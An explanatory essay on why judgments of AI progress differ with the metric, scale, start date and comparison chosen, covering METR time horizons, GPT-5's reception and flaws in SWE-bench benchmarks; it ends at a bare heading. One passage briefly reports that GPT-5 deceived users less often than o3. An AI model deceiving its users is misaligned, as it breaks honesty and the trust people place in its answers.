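# Why observers disagree about how fast AI is progressing, and how the choice of metric drives the disagreement

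## What must be fixed before progress can be called fast or slow

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed unit. Researchers, companies and statistical offices track it through tests of what AI models can do, counts of users, prices and economic statistics. People looking at the same models in the same month often reach opposite conclusions about the pace. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit METR, reported rapid improvement in the abilities AI models need for AI research and development. The next day, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models are far less capable than influential forecasts and extrapolations of METR's measurements imply.

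Observers who call AI progress fast and those who call it slow could both be correct. Either judgment depends on four choices: the quantity measured, the scale, the start date, and the point of comparison, which may be an older technology, a forecast or a company's promise. Most public claims about the speed of AI progress leave out at least one.

### The quantity

Four terms cover most of what people measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. Capability is what a model can do when tested. Adoption is how many people or firms use AI, and how intensively. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually economic output per hour worked. A rise in one need not bring an equal rise in the next. A firm may take years to find a use for a capable model, and a faster worker adds little to output if a colleague's approval is holding up the job.

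In software, observers can reach very different conclusions about progress depending on what they measure. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls that many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but by Narayanan's account they ship software moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. An observer who measures the share of code that AI writes therefore sees a near-complete transformation in about a year, even though it is uncertain how much the software has improved.

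The choice of metric matters even among measures of the models themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of data, and they call its average error on unseen data the pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so a chart of pretraining loss would not have shown it.

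Even when progress is measured in dollars, the rate depends on what is being priced. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got three answers to how fast AI is getting cheaper from one collection of 21,024 posted prices. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product from month to month, and by that method prices fell 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. When Zhu instead held model quality constant, so that a better model at an unchanged price counted as a price cut, prices fell 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The price of a completed task stopped falling. Providers bill by the token, a small chunk of text, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. A seller of tokens, a buyer of finished work and a national statistician would each have good reason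 to use a different figure.

### One improvement on several scales

Observers who agree on what to measure can still express it in different ways. Suppose an AI model does a long task as a series of steps, and a tester checks once a year how often the latest version gets a single step right. The success rates in four successive years are 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%.

| Year | Success per step | Gain in percentage points | Error rate | Steps in a row with a 50% chance of success |
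|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 27.4 |

Measured in percentage points, progress is slowing, because each year's gain is half the last. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink however good the models become. The error rate halves every year, so progress looks steadier by that measure.

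The last column shows how many steps in a row the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the steps are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the next, the chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is *pⁿ*, where *p* is the success rate per step. Setting *pⁿ* equal to 0.5 gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. For the first year that is −0.693 / −0.223, or about 3.1 steps. By the fourth year it is 27.4, and the figure has slightly more than doubled each year, which is exponential growth. When the error rate *e* is small, ln *p* is close to −*e*, so *n* is roughly 0.69 / *e*, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

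The columns are equally valid, but one may be much more useful than the others for a given purpose. Someone who checks every step by hand cares about the number of corrections, and the last improvement saves only 2.5 corrections per hundred steps. Someone who wants to hand over a 25-step job without checking it cares about the chance of success, which rose from 0.4% to 7%, then 28%, then 53%, with the largest gain in percentage points in the last year. A benchmark of hundred-step tasks would have shown scores near zero for two years, then 0.6% in the third and 8% in the fourth. Its readers might well have reported a sudden breakthrough in year four, although the error rate per step had halved each year.

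The 50% mark is also a choice. If the tester asks for an 80% chance of success, the four chains shrink to 1.0, 2.1, 4.4 and 8.8 steps. Each is 3.1 times shorter, but the lengths still double. Two people who require different success rates will therefore disagree about what the model can do now but, in this example, agree about how fast it is improving.

Real models do not behave this neatly. A model may recover from a bad step by correcting its mistake, or fail every step because it misread the instructions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives evidence that failures cluster, at least across repeated attempts at one task. It reanalysed METR's public data, in which each AI model tried the same software task several times. If the attempts had been independent, models would have been expected to succeed every time or fail every time in about 60%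 of cases. They actually did so in 83%. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model will do on a long task, but the arithmetic of the three scales does not depend on its accuracy.

### Ranking models and measuring the distance between them

Saying that progress has sped up or slowed down means comparing one difference with another, which requires an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. An ordinal scale is not enough because it gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, do not show how many seconds separated the runners. Saying that a model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which Celsius lacks.

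A benchmark score counts correct answers, and it can mislead when people read it as an amount of ability. Suppose a mathematics test has 60 school questions, 10 university questions and 30 research questions. Model A can answer only the school questions, model B can also answer the university ones, and model C can answer everything, so they score 60, 70 and 100. The step from B to C looks three times as big as the step from A to B. If the test had 10 school questions and 60 university questions instead, the scores would be 10, 70 and 100, and the first step would look twice as big as the second. The models and their ranking are the same in both cases, and only the mix of questions differs. Designers choose that mix partly by taste and partly by which questions will separate current models.

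Zhu found this problem in real data. The quality-adjusted price index rests on benchmark scores, and some of those benchmarks are flagged for possible contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. When Zhu left out the flagged benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, where 1 is perfect. But the measured rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds the size of the 0.73 headline figure. People often defend a benchmark by pointing to its stable rankings, which is fair if the purpose is to choose a model, but stable rankings don't show that a measured rate of progress is reliable.

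METR tries to avoid this problem by measuring AI ability in a natural unit, time. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Minutes have equal intervals and a true zero, but those properties do not automatically carry over to ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they do, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and let that difficulty vary freely with human working time instead of assuming a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart. Nguyen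 and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question whether a given multiple always represents the same gain in ability.

Reading the horizon in plain hours also leads to odd results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If each hour were an equal amount of ability, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in computing. On a scale of doublings, it added about one and a quarter. The second reading is easier to believe, but that judgment rests on a prior sense of how much better the new model was, not on the data.

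Scores with uncertain spacing are still useful for questions that need only an order. They can show, with some caution, which of two models is better at a kind of task, and when a model first did something that none had done before. They can also support some measurements in other units, such as time or money. If one company's model reaches in October a score that a rival's reached in March, the lag is seven months however the benchmark spaces its points. The falling cost of reaching a fixed score can be measured in the same way. An order alone cannot show that AI is halfway to expert level, or that a 10-point gain this year equals a 10-point gain last year.

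A growth rate can also be more reliable than the levels behind it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of later horizons to earlier ones. The growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. That could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler considers plausible but impossible to test with the public data.

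### The starting date and the comparison

In the four-year example, an observer who starts counting in year 1 finds an average gain of 5.8 percentage points a year, while one who starts in year 3 finds 2.5. An observer who counts halvings of the error rate finds one a year from either date. The starting date matters when the trend bends on the chosen scale, and real trends usually bend somewhere. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was about 56% faster than the long-run rate and about 37% faster than in 2024.

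Greenblatt nevertheless wrote in a tone of lowered expectations. Greenblatt thought there had been reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but nothing like that had happened. Seven months later, progress on the same METR measure was faster than Cotra had expected. In January 2026, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median forecast was 24. Only weeks later, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Cotra pointed out that the measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, much of the difference in tone between the two essays comes from what each author had expected.

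Comparing AI models with people can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them with each other. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Two of them held the top places on Epoch's capability index, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Much of the gap between the two verdicts of November 2026 is of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues judged the pace from METR's own tests of public models, while Naam compared work inside companies with forecasts and called the abilities shown in that work impressive. But Naam also maintains that task lengths in that everyday work are growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. Choosing a different scale or starting date will not settle that claim, which depends on how far skill at tidy, checkable tasks carries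 over to untidy ones.

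## The release of GPT-5, measured from three starting points

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The day before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that using the model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic". Fortune (2025) reported that he also called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks.

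Much of the press soon judged the model more harshly. New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown. Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that most people saw an incremental improvement where OpenAI had promised a big step. The computer scientist Cal Newport suggested in the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that AI might soon settle into gradual advances. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the model "very on-trend" in *GPT-5*, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

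These observers were looking at broadly the same test results and differed mainly in what they compared GPT-5 with. Some compared it with rival models that were a few months old, and some with GPT-4 as it stood in March 2023. Others compared the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the earlier one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### A narrow lead over that summer's models

GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of results for the model, gives 147 for OpenAI's o3-pro and xAI's Grok 4 and 145 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in June or July 2025. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, one point below Grok 4. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI models, it scored 10% and Grok 4 scored 16%. Towards AI's *TAI #165* reported that GPT-5 scored 68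 on a separate index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, one point more than o3 and Grok 4.

GPT-5 was therefore the best available model by most measures, but only by a small margin. This was the comparison that mattered to a company choosing which model to buy that August. It is a weak measure of the pace of progress, because so little time separated the models being compared.

### Where the gain since GPT-4 went

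Epoch AI has also scored OpenAI's earlier models on its index. The scale is arbitrary, but Epoch AI intends equal differences in score to represent equal gains. It refits the index as new results come in, so a model's score can change by a few points.

| Model | Release | Index score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 |
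| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 7.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher than GPT-4. About three-quarters of that gain came from o1-preview, o1 and o3, reasoning models that OpenAI had released earlier without the GPT name. About an eighth came from GPT-5 itself.

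Dividing each gain by the time it took removes most of the contrast. The 2.9-point gain over o3 took 113 days, a rate of about 9.5 points a year. The gain over GPT-4 took 2.4 years, a rate of about 9.9 points a year. People who called GPT-5 a minor update and people who called it a huge advance on GPT-4 were describing nearly the same rate of progress.

The reasoning models still gave some reason to suspect a slowdown. The score had risen at about 19 points a year from o1-preview to o3, twice the rate from o3 to GPT-5. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that six months had passed without another big jump and that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns, though Lee added that it was hard to know. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the rate from o3 to GPT-5 could have been from 5 to 15 points a year.

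Frequent releases make each advance look smaller. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Suppose the best score rises steadily by 14 points a year. If a single frontier company releases a model every 29 months, each release brings a gain of 34 points. If several companies compete and a new leader appears every seven weeks, each leads the previous one by less than 2 points, which is about the margin of error on a single score. Progress is equally fast in both cases, but only the single company's releases feel like breakthroughs.

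The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that ChatGPT ran on technology nearly a year old when it appeared in late 2022. GPT-4 followed within months. People who had never used a language model before saw several years of progress in one winter, and many seem to have taken that pace as normal.

### The "wall" of late 2024

Most of the points in the table date from a period when commentators were debating whether progress had stopped. In November 2024 The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, code-named Orion, had improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg followed with reports of diminishing returns at several leading companies. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had warned of this since 2022. *Has AI Progress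 Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) quotes him as saying that "now it seems like we are stuck". Altman posted that "there is no wall".

Booth noted that people on all sides had something to gain. AI companies needed investors to believe in continued progress. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that gains from bigger models had levelled off, but he was also running a start-up with less computing power than its rivals. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, suspected that high expectations were part of the problem. He had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom had thought the next models would be able to write a PhD thesis.

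Less than a month after Booth's article, o1 scored 6 points above the best earlier model on Epoch's index. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, and the best score on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks rose from 2% to 25% within months. Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that most big news sites did not mention the announcement. The next day, the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but now took that back. The new gains were in graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, where most readers could not see them. Readers also could not try o3 themselves until OpenAI released it in April.

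The November reports were based on good evidence that pretraining, one way of improving models, was producing smaller gains than before. Models that relied mainly on pretraining had gained less than 3 points in the 14 months to May 2024. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, and it scored 137.6, below the smaller o1. Many readers took the evidence about pretraining as evidence about AI in general.

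### What the number 5 promised

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, people had used "GPT-5" to mean the next generation of AI ever since GPT-4 came out. Earlier GPT releases had given them reason to expect a large advance. By Lee's account, GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, GPT-3 was the first that could do many different tasks without retraining, and GPT-4 was so far ahead that competitors needed a year to catch up.

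The name GPT-5 also implied that OpenAI had greatly scaled up pretraining again. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said publicly that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the model before, and that GPT-5 had not. GPT-5 therefore did not test whether bigger models are better, although some observers treated it as if it did. A sceptic can reply that the lack of a scale-up is itself evidence against scaling, because GPT-4.5 was scaled up and disappointed. Altman, quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-5*, gave a different but compatible explanation. He said that chips were short, and that OpenAI could have built another giant model but could not have served it to everyone who wanted it.

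Wildeford and Lee both think OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1. GPT-5 would then have been released in 2024, 14 points above GPT-4o, and the August 2025 model would have been a routine update with a decimal version number. The headlines would probably have been different, even with the same models and release dates.

### Comparing two jumps on different tests

When Lovely asked Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, which benchmarks showed a smaller leap with GPT-5, Wilkins named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

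No model could have repeated the earlier jump on these tests, because GPT-4 had already scored 86% and 67%, leaving room for gains of at most 14 and 33 points. On HumanEval, the later jump was larger when measured by the proportional reduction in errors. GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the ceiling by using different benchmarks for each jump. It picked tests that the AI community cited widely between the two releases, favouring those on which the older model had struggled, and compared the gains in percentage points. For the jump to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 (a set of hard competition problems) and a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics contest). Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 on these three, so it used the earliest versions it could, which were a June 2023 update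 for the first two and GPT-4 Turbo for the mock AIME. It called the resulting gains a loose lower bound. Its model pages now give the original GPT-4's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME.

| Jump | Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | MMLU | 44% | 86% | 42 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 67 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 36% | 86% | 50 |
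| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Mock AIME | 1% | 91% | 90 |

Epoch concluded that both jumps were dramatic on the tests that mattered at the time. It called its method naive and its choice of benchmarks subjective. That choice favours large gains, because a test on which the older model did badly leaves room to improve, and people tend to cite a test while models' scores on it are rising. Other tests that were prominent in 2025 would have shown much smaller gains. GPT-5 scored 10% on ARC-AGI-2 and 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, so it cannot have gained more than 10 points on the first and 25 on the second, even if GPT-4 would have scored zero.

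The method is a fair answer to the claim that progress had stalled, because if it had, GPT-5 would not have done far better than GPT-4 on any hard test. But it cannot show whether the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which requires measuring both on one scale. The only such scale Epoch offered was METR's time horizon, which grew 36-fold in the first jump and 25-fold in the second. But the first jump took 34 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

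Even equal gains in score may not be equally important. Lovely argues that the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 crossed a threshold when they learned to follow plain instructions, and that later gains of the same size could hardly change as much. By contrast, one commentator quoted by TheZvi believes that the jumps in ability have been getting smaller since GPT-2 but that each has been more useful than the last, because models can do many jobs only once they are reliable enough.

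### What users, testers and buyers saw

Many of the complaints in August 2025 were about the product rather than the model's ability. OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router, which chooses the version of GPT-5 that answers a question, failed at launch, and that OpenAI had to restore the older models for paying users. Some people missed GPT-4o's personality.

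Many users also used a weaker version of GPT-5 than the one in the benchmark tables. When Artificial Analysis (2025) tested it at four levels of reasoning effort, it set a record at the highest level but was close to GPT-4.1, a model from April, at the lowest. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has made the related point that progress looks faster to people who follow the slow, expensive models than to those who follow the quick, cheap ones.

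Experienced testers disagreed too. Wildeford reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better at mathematics. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, found the model phenomenal despite the overpromising. GPT-5 also came first in every category on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. Wildeford gives this ranking little weight because most voters ask questions that are no longer hard enough to distinguish the best models from good ones.

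Price left less room for disagreement. According to Lovely's figures, a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton University tested GPT-5 on tasks ranging from scientific research to customer service, and told Heikkilä and colleagues that it consistently performed in the middle tier but was cheap and much faster than other models.

Judgments of GPT-5's reliability also depend on the comparison. Wildeford reported that GPT-5 made things up less often than its predecessors and deceived users less than o3. A YouTube reviewer whom Newport followed easily got it to invent facts. A lower error rate is progress for someone who already checks the answers, but it may be of little use to someone hoping to stop checking them.

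### Marcus's case and the replies

Marcus judged GPT-5 by what the industry had promised. In *GPT-5 hot take*, published on release day, Marcus acknowledged good progress on many fronts and a good price. But after the field had spent, by Marcus's estimate, more than half a trillion dollars, GPT-5 was "still part of the pack". It trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a result OpenAI left out of its launch presentation, and none of the problems Marcus had predicted would persist appeared to be solved. Marcus told Heikkilä and colleagues that GPT-5 had been the icon of the plan to reach AGI by scaling, "and it didn't work". Marcus also told Newport that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, whatever the benchmarks showed.

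Wildeford agreed that GPT-5 was incremental and that experts found it unexciting, but thought it disappointed only people with unrealistic expectations. The model's METR time horizon was a little below Wildeford's central forecast and well inside the 90% range. Wildeford also conceded that GPT-5 was strong evidence against the idea, common after the o3 announcement, that reinforcement learning could bring extremely fast progress within 2025. Lee found GPT-5 the most capable model they had used, but not the breakthrough its name had led people to expect.

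Lovely objected that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals released in the previous few months, but remembered GPT-4 in comparison with much older technology. This is a good reply to New Scientist, which drew a conclusion about pace. It has less force against Marcus, because a company can break a promise while its models improve on schedule. Marcus's argument is weakest where he infers from the broken promise that scaling has failed, since GPT-5 was not a large scale-up.

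### What later models showed

AI has kept improving since GPT-5, at least on benchmarks, contrary to the suggestion that it might not get much better. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models at its release, and Epoch AI later ranked it 71st of 242. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 has since risen to 96%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, GPT-5 scored 22% and the best model now scores 100%. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists GPT-4 at 122 on the version of the index behind these late-2026 results. On the same version, GPT-5 scores 150 and the best model so far scores 173. That is a gain of 28 points in the 29 months before GPT-5 and 23 in the 16 months or less after it.

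Lee's suspicion about reasoning models did not hold up either. In the ten months after GPT-5, the best score rose at about 15 points a year, faster than it had between o3 and GPT-5. Newport had compared post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, to tuning an ordinary car that would never become a Ferrari. The later gains are hard to reconcile with that comparison. It is harder to use an index built from benchmarks to settle Newport's narrower complaint that the improvements were concentrated in areas such as programming. Wildeford's view that progress was on trend held up best and was, if anything, too cautious.

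Marcus was right that GPT-5 was one of several models with similar abilities, and no AI company has since opened a lead as large as GPT-4's. The ARC-AGI-2 result is no longer good evidence of a lasting weakness. It is still fair to ask whether companies find each year's models much more useful than the previous year's, since benchmark scores don't measure this.

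## SWE-bench Verified and what a saturated benchmark shows

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. After OpenAI published it in August 2024, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and asked other developers to stop too. The best score had risen by only 6 percentage points in six months, and OpenAI no longer believed that further gains meant better programming. By June Anthropic was reporting a score of 95%.

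A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Some observers conclude from a saturated benchmark that AI has mastered the work it tests, others that progress has stalled, and others that the benchmark was never much good.

### How the test works

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each problem starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and later resolved. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. It gets credit only if the changed code passes a set of automated tests that the model never sees. Some of these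 tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already passed and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

The tests come from the pull request, the code change a human programmer originally proposed to fix the issue. They check that programmer's solution, so a different solution can be correct and still fail. Many of the early problems were unfair for this reason or because the issue was too vague. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem, and kept 500 for the Verified set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports 93 reviewers. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems, or 25 to 50, were still faulty.

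### A plateau that ended

CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* lists successive scores of 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3%, 80.9%, 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude models. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the 95.0% score that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in June 2026.

OpenAI made its decision when scores were rising most slowly. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, so the share of failed problems fell by about a quarter. In the next four months, that share fell by about three-quarters, from 19.1% to 5.0%. The slowdown therefore did not mark a limit on the models or the highest score the test allowed. But the later rise is also hard to interpret, because of what OpenAI had found in the problems that models were failing.

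Some movement in such curves comes from changes in testing rather than in the models. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its test environments, token limits and scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch's main chart now leaves out the older results. Companies have also left out problems that wouldn't run on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions probably matter much less. Epoch found that dropping 16 problems changed one model's score by a tenth of a point.

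### What OpenAI found in the failures

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the problems (59.4%) were so flawed that even the best model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

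In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one, the task was to make a tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that gave its function another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For one of these, the programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the problem described only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 had other faults.

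OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full 500, which is already well above Epoch's earlier estimate. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other flaw was contamination from training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for details they could only have memorized in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of the description and the solution when given only a problem's identification number.

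GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew which software version had introduced the setting.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. There is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points this added to any score, so its conclusion goes further than its published results.

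A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 83.6%. A model that scores 95% on all 500 fails only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82, but the score alone is not enough to tell why. The model may have remembered the solutions, or it may have worked out from the surrounding code what the tests were likely to require, which is a real skill. The engineers may also have been too quick to call some problems impossible.

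### Four causes of a flat curve

A curve that flattens near the top can have at least four causes, and each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | What is happening | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery | Models can do nearly everything the test was meant to measure | Scores stay high on new problems of the same kind |
| Label errors | The grader rejects correct answers | Experts who review the failures find good solutions among them |
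| Contamination | Models recall answers, so scores bunch together whatever their ability | Models can recite the problems, and their scores drop on unpublished ones |
| Ceiling | The test has no problems hard enough to register further improvement | The same models separate again on harder problems |

The causes can occur together. Contamination can hide label errors, as it probably did when GPT-5.2 passed tests that no one could have satisfied from the description alone. A flat curve may also mean that the models have stopped improving, in which case scores on harder and newer tests should be flat too.

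Given the audit's findings, label errors are a good explanation for much of the plateau. A score of 80.9% is close to the 83.6% a model would get by solving everything but the 82 bad problems. If we assume that models failed all 82, their failure rate on the other 418 fell from about 10% to 3% during the six "flat" months, which would be fast progress. That assumption is too strict, since GPT-5.2 passed some nearly impossible problems, but the example shows how much a few dozen bad problems can distort a trend.

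Results on harder coding benchmarks give little support to the idea that the models had stalled. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 29.3% on the much harder FrontierCode, up from 13.4%. The same upgrade looks like a solid improvement on the first benchmark and a doubling on the second.

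### Rapid progress or an easy target

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, but it stopped being useful even faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Such a rise could mean explosive progress, since models that had failed three-quarters of a set of real programming tasks could do four-fifths of them by the end of the year. It could also mean that the tasks were easier than they looked, or that companies had optimized their models for them. Both benchmarks draw on public code that developers also use for training, and a company that expects customers to compare a particular score has good reason to train for that kind of problem. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds that most coding benchmarks mainly test whether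 a model can follow long, careful specifications, while users tend to give short, incomplete ones. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and designed FrontierCode, so it has an interest in finding older tests inadequate.

OpenAI then also audited the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher checking their work, judged 200 of these to be broken. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 of the 286 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

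Some of these faults lowered scores, as in the older benchmark, but others raised them. The engineers' most common objection, which applied to 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete fix. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks.

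Fable 5 did much better on FrontierCode, whose tasks are private. This is good evidence of a real improvement in programming, since training only for the public tests should not have produced such a gain. But the steepness of the SWE-Bench Pro curve is a poor measure of how large the improvement was, because the curve also depends on how hard the tasks were, how many were broken and how closely they resembled the training data.

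### Passing the tests and being accepted

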